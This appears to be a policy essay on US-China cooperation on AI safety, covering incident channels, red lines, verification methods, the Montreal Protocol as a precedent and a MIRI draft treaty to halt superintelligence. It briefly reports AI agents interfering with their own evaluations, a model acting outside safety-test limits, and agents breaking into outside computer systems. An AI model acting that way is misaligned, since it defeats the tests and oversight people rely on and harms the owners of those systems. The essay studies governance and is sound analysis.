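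The record of such channels is poor. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. This precedent is especially worrying because the alert system is meant for the same situation, in which the country at fault is trying to explain. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the two countries could easily set up the system but questions whether they would use it effectively. Harjani also points out that the system excludes companies, though they would usually know about an accident first.

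A third gain would be agreement on when to slow down. Wagman proposes that the United States and China agree on warning signs instead of a permanent speed limit. Examples include AI doing much more AI research by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and an unusual jump in compute use. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified steps before reaching it.

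The leader would normally reach each threshold first, so a threshold would restrain American companies before Chinese ones. This makes the idea more attractive to Beijing than to Washington. Some of the warning signs have arguably appeared already. OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with their own evaluation in July, and negotiators would have to decide whether that counts.

Including China also matters because Chinese systems can go wrong. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models that acted outside the intended limits of safety tests this summer. Western democracies can't write rules for Moonshot, but a joint agreement could build on Chinese practice. In 2024, 17 companies signed voluntary safety commitments drafted by a Chinese state think tank. However, taking part in talks does not bind a company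 to any rule, and the official talks have not yet produced one for any developer.

China would also find it harder to dismiss rules it had helped to write. Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Chinese state media have accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Developing countries that buy Chinese technology might accept a joint rule more readily than an American one.

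### What it can lose

A government that shares safety research can help its rival compete, because such research sometimes makes AI more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. This method helped make models follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, but it also made them much more useful.

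The earlier example of three developers shows roughly when sharing is still worthwhile. Their combined yearly risk was 3.0% with two careful developers and 1.5% with three. Suppose the careful ones share their safeguards with the third, but this also helps it build more powerful systems, which triples its remaining risk from 0.5% to 1.5%. The total is then 2.5%, still below the 3.0% without sharing. Sharing increases the risk of an accident only if the more powerful systems more than quadruple the third developer's remaining risk. This calculation leaves out the military and economic disadvantages of helping a rival, which hawks worry about most.

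Talks can also expose secrets. To test whether a model could help someone attack the power grid, experts may need to know where the grid is weak, and a rival could use that knowledge. But some safety technology can be shared with less risk. In the early 1960s, the United States gave its Cold War rival, the Soviet Union, basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. It could do so because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. Some AI safety methods may be harder to explain without revealing details of the systems they protect.

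Including a rival may weaken an agreement's text. The AI summits' most specific promises came from Seoul, where China did not sign the ministers' statement. But the governments that signed failed to agree on risk thresholds, so China can't have been the only obstacle.

Hawks also argue that talks favour whoever benefits from delay. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who supports dialogue, concedes that long negotiations preserve the status quo, and that this is almost certainly China's aim in some fields. Either government might want to announce a dialogue and then do nothing. In 2015, the two countries promised not to conduct or knowingly support the cyber-theft of trade secrets with the intent of giving their companies an advantage. The promise didn't last and couldn't be enforced, because neither country trusted the other to judge intent. Delay does less harm if governments keep acting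 at home. A dialogue with China doesn't prevent the United States from requiring its own companies to test their models.

Other disputes can take over the talks. According to an article in China-US Focus, official AI talks tend to stall on technology restrictions and sanctions. American complaints have the same effect. On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation. China called the accusation groundless. Kimmel wants to leave subjects such as export controls to economic channels. That would be sensible, but it will be hard while Bessent leads both sets of talks.

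Truss wanted Britain to work with its allies instead, and inviting a rival can offend them. The United States, Britain's main ally, showed little sign of offence, as the White House confirmed that Vice-President Kamala Harris would attend Bletchley while the Chinese invitation stood. Allies may have more reason to resent talks between Washington and Beijing that don't include them.

The last drawback is moral. Truss accused the Chinese state of using technology to oppress millions of people, and a place at a summit can help such a government look like a responsible power. Limiting talks to shared catastrophes reduces this problem, because nobody has to endorse China's censorship to discuss engineered viruses. But photographs of the leaders together can still help Beijing's image. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the talks achieve, and so far they have achieved little.

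### What China risks

Chinese officials have their own reasons to be wary. George Chen, a partner at a consultancy that advises companies on Asia, told Lim and Kok that China sees a "zero sum" American attitude as the main problem. Kimmel thinks China may regard proposals to declare compute or pause training as hidden attempts to contain its rise. China appears to be building up its nuclear forces instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and Kimmel expects it to take a similar approach to AI.

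American statements give these suspicions some support. Chu described talks partly as a way to find weaknesses that the United States could exploit, and a Chinese official who read this would have good reason to say less. In a September essay, Amodei called for slower development and also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world. A pause that froze the present ranking would suit American companies better than Chinese ones.

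China would give up more on some subjects than on others. Many of its best models are open-weight, so American researchers can already download and test them. An exchange about model testing would therefore reveal less about China than about the United States, whose best models are closed. Inspections of chips and data centres would be more sensitive for China because they could show how well its companies are getting around American export controls.

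### Subjects that rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to sort safety topics by the danger of researching them with a rival. Their paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), covers four ways joint research could backfire. The research could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They then rated four areas of research on these risks.

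| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

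*Protocols* are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a model's parameters from theft. They carry the least risk because they mostly record what both sides already know, though states can still push for standards that favor their own companies.

*Verification* research looks for ways to confirm claims, for example about how much compute a developer used or whether it trained a model on a particular dataset. A rival that helped design a verification method could hide a flaw in it and use it to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders who find flaws.

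*Evaluations* are riskier because testers try to bring out a model's best performance. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some products. *Infrastructure*, meaning shared tools or computing power, scores worst because a rival could use a computing cluster built for safety research to develop something dangerous.

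The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they cover risks but not benefits. Protocols may be safe partly because they add little new. The verification rating applies to research on methods, but using those methods could mean letting foreign inspectors into data centres, where they might learn about hardware and security systems. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by allowing observation flights only with certified sensors of a set resolution. AI inspectors could likewise carry instruments that record only compute, if engineers can build them.

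Kimmel asked 13 people to rate twelve topics for official talks by feasibility and importance. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in US-China dialogues, and six worked on unofficial dialogues. The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of progress: nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The six who worked on unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and importance, the top topics were nuclear risk, threats from non-state actors, biosecurity controls on models, and AI's role in chemical, biological and similar weapons. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the officials' pessimism deserves weight because they had tried to negotiate with China.

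These results conflict somewhat with the ratings in the table. Rivals have the clearest common interest in keeping weapons from terrorists, but tests for weapons-related abilities involve some of the most sensitive knowledge. The two governments could discuss how to respond to the danger without sharing the tests. They could, for instance, compare rules for screening DNA orders or agree on how much help from a model is too much. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the American think tank IAPS, would allow technical exchange about one kind of test, for abilities that could help an AI system evade human oversight.

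Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese documents and found considerable overlap in concerns about transparency and reliability. But similar words can have different meanings. Kimmel notes that Xi's calls for "secure and controllable" AI may refer to protecting users or to protecting China's technology from foreign threats.

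A Chinese list of topics has a different emphasis. In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, a piece by Tsinghua researchers, Wang sees some agreement on basic principles for military AI but expects more from talks on AI's social effects and its use against crime and terrorism. Many Americans would find it hard to accept terrorism as a subject, because China has justified mass surveillance in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism.

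The Western lists are less independent of one another than they look. Siddiqui co-wrote both the risk ratings and the comparison of documents, and Kimmel took some of the survey's topics from that comparison. Agreement among the lists is therefore only modest evidence that governments would choose the same subjects.

### What scientists from both countries have signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have produced the boldest joint statements. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes the Beijing meeting where participants agreed on a set of red lines. They wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyber-attacks. The next day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm. Two years later,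 AI agents from several American companies had broken into outside computer systems, so the statement did not stop developers from building systems that cross at least one of the lines.

Participants at the next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, discussed enforcement. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that they also wanted countries to prepare for AI emergencies. The full statement, published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross the red lines. It suggests that countries could make access to their markets depend on meeting global standards. Chinese and Western scientists endorsed something like the penalty in Nordhaus's climate club, which governments have been unwilling to adopt even among friendly countries.

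A 2025 statement from Shanghai repeated the call for red lines and also called for research on AI that is safe by design, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on AI safety in China. The most recent meeting, in London in 2026, focused on criminals and terrorists. Its declaration warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyber-attack abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories asked states to protect critical infrastructure and strengthen the safeguards on frontier models.

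This request is easier for governments to accept than the red lines were, because states can oppose terrorists without limiting themselves. The change of subject may also reflect how quickly the cyber danger grew. The statement still mentions loss of control, but as one of the challenges ahead.

Singapore has organised a broader process that includes companies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) drew on more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and many other contributors, 2026), came out in July. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part, as did staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

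The contributors agreed on what to study, but not on what to prohibit. They compare some safety research to the accident information that Boeing and Airbus share, which helps both companies without giving either much of an advantage. They say rivals could also gain by cooperating on subjects such as risk thresholds. They also want research on hardware that would let a company or a state prove that it is keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. If it worked, such hardware would partly answer both the hawks' objection and China's.

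Contributors to the Singapore Consensus took part as individuals. They included people from British, Japanese, South Korean and EU government bodies and from a Chinese state think tank, but nobody from a US government agency. The Singapore Consensus therefore shows that experts in rival companies can agree on a research agenda, but it is much weaker evidence about what the US government would accept.

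### Who should do the talking

Only governments can make binding promises, but official talks are the most exposed to political crises and bargaining over trade. They can also fail because of poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings who used to work in the White House, calls the Biden administration's AI talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived expecting different agendas and outcomes.

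Track II dialogues carry less political risk than official talks. In the same conversation, David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, says experts can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". Officials also rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one subject. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the participants worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to talk directly.

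It is hard to know whether Track II talks accomplish anything. Founders Pledge recommends funding them, yet its *Theories of change for Track II diplomacy* describes public accounts of their value as often "extremely fuzzy". The official dialogue on AI followed the Brookings–Tsinghua one, but it might have happened anyway.

Meetings of scientists can produce clear statements quickly, as the Venice meeting did in three days. Those who attend tend to be worried about AI already, so their agreement may be weak evidence of what their colleagues or governments think. They also know more technical detail than diplomats do, so they are more likely to give away something useful by accident. Organisers can reduce this danger by choosing safer topics from the table.

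The remaining option is for like-minded states to begin among themselves and invite rivals later. This protects secrets and allows a stronger first agreement, but a rival that joins late may see the rules as designed to be used against it. The rival's developers would also not be covered early on, when the rules could do the most good.

Britain's plan for Bletchley combined two of these formats, and that is probably the best approach. Allies can share the details of dangerous tests, while a wider group that includes China works on incident alerts, risk thresholds and verification methods. Both groups can start at once. This would not satisfy someone who thinks any meeting rewards Beijing, or a Chinese official who thinks the allied group exists to keep China behind. But it would keep most of the secrets among allies, and the two sides could warn each other about accidents before they trust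 each other.

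## Can an agreement that starts small grow to cover everyone?

A group of allies that writes its own AI rules will eventually need countries that had no part in writing them. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer grew to include such countries. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, signed it on the first day, in September 1987. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to it.

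### How the ozone treaty grew

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These gases drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed at Montreal to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. China and India did not sign.

The Montreal Protocol started with few members, but they used most of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from members that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption (UK Foreign Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The United States and the Soviet Union both ratified it in 1988, before it took effect. One clause let a country finish factories that it had already started and provided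 for in its laws, which suited the Soviet five-year plan.

The Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and later to stop importing products containing CFCs. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market open to non-members shrank as more countries joined, until staying out made little sense.

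Suppose joining costs a country 20, while losing all its trade in these goods would cost it 50. If members make up 30% of its market, staying out costs it 15, which is less than the cost of joining, so it has no reason to join. Once members make up more than 40%, joining costs it less than staying out. A treaty that takes effect only when its members account for two-thirds of world consumption would start well above that level.

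The ban also had an exemption that AI coalitions could copy. Members could keep importing from a non-member if the members found that that country fully complied with the treaty's limits and trade rules and had reported the data to prove it.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries more time and, later, money. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person could delay each cut by ten years. The original text promised help with substitutes but specified no amount, and China and India held out for more. In 1990 members set up a fund of $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million extra if large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

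A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, the American firm DuPont, made about a quarter. DuPont publicly backed international limits in 1986. It expected to sell the substitutes, and a treaty would force customers to buy them.

Members also tightened the limits after the treaty took effect. A two-thirds majority, representing at least half of members' consumption, could deepen the cuts for everyone, including members that voted against them. The climate talks have no such rule. By 1992 members had replaced the plan to halve CFCs with one to phase them out completely in rich countries by 1996.

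Countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of these substances above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole. Scientists estimated in 2022 that the ozone layer would recover by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world.

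The ozone hole in 2026 was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes its size to a strong polar vortex, a ring of wind that traps cold air. The hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to do three things at once: attract broad participation, make members comply and require deep cuts. The UN climate convention does the first two because it requires no cuts. The Montreal Protocol did all three for ozone.

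### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

The Montreal Protocol may get too much credit for the early cuts. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that the reductions of the late 1980s were consistent with each country following its own interest. National income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in those reductions.

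The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and produce more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancers, even if no other country acted. The United States therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because it stood to gain from cutting CFCs on its own.

Self-interest explains why rich countries started the agreement, but it explains less well why everyone else followed. China and India joined only after they were offered money, and South Korea, a large exporter of cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992 when the trade restrictions threatened its sales. Most plausibly, rich countries founded the group out of self-interest, and the money and trade restrictions then made it grow.

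### What AI shares with ozone

AI also has a few decisive producers, and the makers of advanced chips are in a stronger position than DuPont was. Poorer countries want AI much as they wanted refrigerators, so members could offer them access to it in return for joining. A coalition of rich democracies that included the United States would have enough of the world's compute to pass a two-thirds threshold like Montreal's.

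Reaching that threshold would be less likely to bring every country into an AI agreement, though. In the example above, an excluded country lost 50 because it had nowhere else to trade. If China can make its own chips and models, it might lose only 15. With a joining cost of 20, it would stay out even if every other country had joined.

It is also less certain that an agreement would serve its founders' own interests, because governments disagree about the danger and there is no official estimate like the American one for CFCs to persuade the doubters.

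AI lacks several other conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol grow. Unlike CFCs, frontier AI brings military power and has no safe substitute that a company like DuPont could sell. A country that stayed out of the Protocol for five years did a little extra damage, but one country outside an AI agreement might cause a catastrophe by itself.

Cheating is also harder to detect in AI, because an illegal training run leaves nothing in the air that a monitoring station abroad could pick up. By contrast, scientists discovered from air samples in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced around half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted.

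### A halt led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the most detailed plan for an AI agreement that starts with two powers and then spreads. It contains a full draft treaty with commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while leaving existing AI services running.

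The main limit is on the number of calculations used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded this limit, which is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the training in writing. Smaller projects would need no permission.

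A second limit, on hardware, makes the first enforceable. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared building open to inspection. Sixteen of these chips running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden group of chips could not easily train a forbidden model.

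Better methods would undermine both limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after four years developers would need only 1/81 as much, and the 16 chips could do in nine days what now takes two years. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips.

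### How others would join, or be stopped

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause in AI development would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up, so the agreement has to spread quickly.

Members' requests to buy AI chips would be approved by default, while outsiders' requests would normally be refused. Reluctant states could face sanctions. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up its large chip clusters first. The Paris Agreement lets a country leave without penalty.

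The bombing clause is the weakest part of the MIRI plan. Members would promise not to treat a bombing as a provocation, but countries outside the agreement would not be bound by that promise, and some countries that might stay out have nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban could work slowly and without physically hurting anyone. The MIRI plan has to be harsher because it assumes that a single failure could be fatal.

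Another problem is that an executive council, at first just the United States and China, could amend the treaty for all members. If India or France joined, it would have to accept future rules without a vote on them. The council could add more countries, but the draft does not say which ones or when. The Montreal Protocol gave every member a vote, and its members still tightened the rules quickly.

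The two powers might also distrust each other's veto. A surprise inspection needs the council's consensus, so China could block one in China and the United States could block one in the United States. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each use its own spies and satellites, and blocking an inspection would itself look suspicious.

Scher and colleagues answer several objections to their plan. One is that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few company heads would concentrate power far more. Another is that AI will solve the safety problem during a short pause. They reply that early systems may be neither trustworthy nor capable enough. Both replies are reasonable if superintelligence is near and hard to control. Someone who doubts either point will see enormous sacrifices in the plan, including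 the American lead in AI, which Scher and colleagues admit it gives up.

Events may also have weakened one of the plan's assumptions. The draft mainly restricts training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that AI systems could do much to advance AI research themselves. If they could, according to the draft, governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which is much more invasive. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote the large majority of its new code.

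### How inspectors could check

Any serious limit on AI, whoever starts it, depends on verification. The table covers the main methods and how Scher and colleagues judged them in 2025.

| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | Who owns large numbers of chips | Feasible for new chips, harder for old or smuggled ones |
| Satellites and electricity data | Large data centres | Works now for the largest sites |
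| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Whether chips are where the owner declared, and switched on | Routine in nuclear plants, but no AI agreement uses them |
| Limits on the cables between chips | Whether a site can train models or only run them | Possible with current methods of training |
| Repeating a sample of declared work | Whether an operator reported its work truthfully | Proposed, but needs development |
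| Controls built into chips | What a chip is doing, without a visit | Not yet secure, perhaps two to five years away |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and banned research | Possible now, but depends on protecting the people who speak |

How easily a hidden data centre can be found depends mostly on its size. One with 100,000 top chips uses well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and is almost impossible to hide. Intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000 chips. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be very difficult. Sixteen chips use about as much power as fifteen or twenty American homes, so no satellite would detect them. Enforcing the MIRI limit on the smallest clusters therefore relies on sales records, police work and informants.

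Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. Training a large model requires much faster data exchange between chips than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could therefore make owners install slower connections that would let a site run a model but not train a large one. A new training method that worked over slow connections would make this restriction ineffective, which is one reason the draft would ban research into such methods.

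Inspectors already monitor private sites in other industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities, and each American nuclear power plant has two resident government inspectors. But nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, which looks the same whatever its owner plans to do with it. AI inspectors would have to find out what a computer is calculating without seeing company or military secrets. Better chips might make that possible, but for now inspection would require people on site or switching the chips off.

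A ban on research would be the hardest rule to check. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of leading AI companies at around 5,000, few enough to interview. But a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could still escape notice. Whistleblowers might be the only way to learn of such work, so the draft offers them asylum and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak, though the countries where they would most need this protection are the least likely to honour it.

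Many people inside the companies want governments to build these tools. On 28 July 2026, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

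The statement is good evidence that the tools do not exist, since the signatories would know. It is weaker evidence that their companies would accept limits, because a company gives up nothing by asking for the ability to slow down. The signatories work for American-owned firms, so the statement does not show what Chinese developers would accept. Still, DuPont's support for limits also began as a general statement, a year before the Montreal Protocol.

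### Three routes to a worldwide agreement

One route is for a coalition to widen, as Amodei hopes a coalition of democracies would. Its great advantage is that willing governments can begin now. The Montreal Protocol is often used as the model, but its founding group included both superpowers of the time, so a coalition without China would be attempting something harder.

Another route is a deal between the great powers that others then join. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty grew this way. The United States and the Soviet Union largely wrote it, it took effect in 1970 after they, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it, and it now has about 190 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea left and did the same. That is a good record for a treaty on nuclear weapons, but by the MIRI paper's standard, under which one outsider with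 superintelligence threatens everyone, even one such failure would be too many.

The remaining route is to wait for a disaster and be ready for it. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, March 2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that binding coordination on frontier AI is close to impossible at present, because the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty and China cannot accept outsiders examining its models. They argue that a crisis could make inaction a worse option than agreement, and give as examples the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter international rules for banks, and the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident.

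After Chernobyl, governments agreed within five months on a duty to warn each other of nuclear accidents, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already drafted guidelines. They did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. This suggests that a disaster mainly speeds up agreement on measures that governments have already prepared.

Wilkinson and colleagues draw a similar lesson but stress that they do not want a crisis. They recommend writing treaty texts in advance, agreeing on red lines, giving AI safety institutes formal powers in an emergency and preparing ways to shut models down. They also warn that crises often produce rules, but not reliably good ones, and cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a cautionary example.

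The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test of whether a disaster can prompt wider agreement. "Pacing the Frontier" followed within weeks, and the American and Chinese governments announced an incident channel in September, though the break-in may not have been the cause. No government adopted a binding limit. A larger disaster might achieve more, but humanity might not recover from it, so it would be reckless to rely on disaster alone to bring about agreement.

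The ozone treaty combined all three routes. In March 1985, governments signed a framework convention that set no limits, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. Alarm at the discovery then helped negotiators add limits, the superpowers took part, and trade rules and money brought in other countries. For AI, draft texts and verification tools would be useful on every route, and governments can fund them before agreeing on which route to take.

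An agreement between the great powers best fits the danger of losing control of AI, since two countries have most of the compute. But a single election or a quarrel over Taiwan could rule it out more easily than the other options. A coalition is the better way to begin on testing and safety standards, because it can do some good there even if China never joins.

### One central body or many?

An agreement that grows also needs an institution to run it. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of trade, environmental and arms-control bodies to compare the case for one central AI organisation with the case for many overlapping ones.

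A central body would have more political weight, and poorer countries could follow one set of meetings instead of dozens. It could also limit *forum shopping*, in which a government takes its case to whichever organisation suits it best. But large organisations are slow to change, and they face a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than having many separate bodies.

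The Montreal Protocol largely avoided this trade-off by keeping to one narrow subject rather than covering chemicals in general. It has its own fund, expert panels and voting rules. This suggests that AI governance could use a central body for large-scale training, where one gap could defeat the whole agreement, and separate bodies for medicine, elections and copyright.

Speed would still be a problem. In an emergency, the MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the training limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council must agree. No climate body can act nearly that fast. But this gives one official a lot of power over a very valuable industry, so companies and governments would fight hard over the appointment.

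### When a coalition becomes a bloc

An early coalition may stop growing because its members come to value keeping others out. From 1949, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to coordinate restrictions on exports of weapons, nuclear materials and later advanced electronics to communist countries. The Soviet Union could do nothing to qualify for membership, because the restrictions were meant to weaken it. CoCom closed in 1994, and Russia helped found its looser successor only after the Cold War had ended.

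CoCom did what its members wanted, but a coalition that hopes to include its rivals has to be built differently from the start. Companies that profit from a protected market will lobby to keep it, and officials who have spent years calling a country a threat will find it hard to recommend admitting it. Meanwhile, the excluded country will develop its own suppliers, which makes the coalition's offer less valuable each year.

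The Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members that follow its rules is a precedent for selling chips to China on safety conditions alone. An AI coalition could publish those conditions and let independent inspectors decide who meets them, though this would not answer the military objection to the sales. If members won't sell to a rival that meets every safety condition, they have formed a military alliance and should not expect it to grow into a worldwide agreement.
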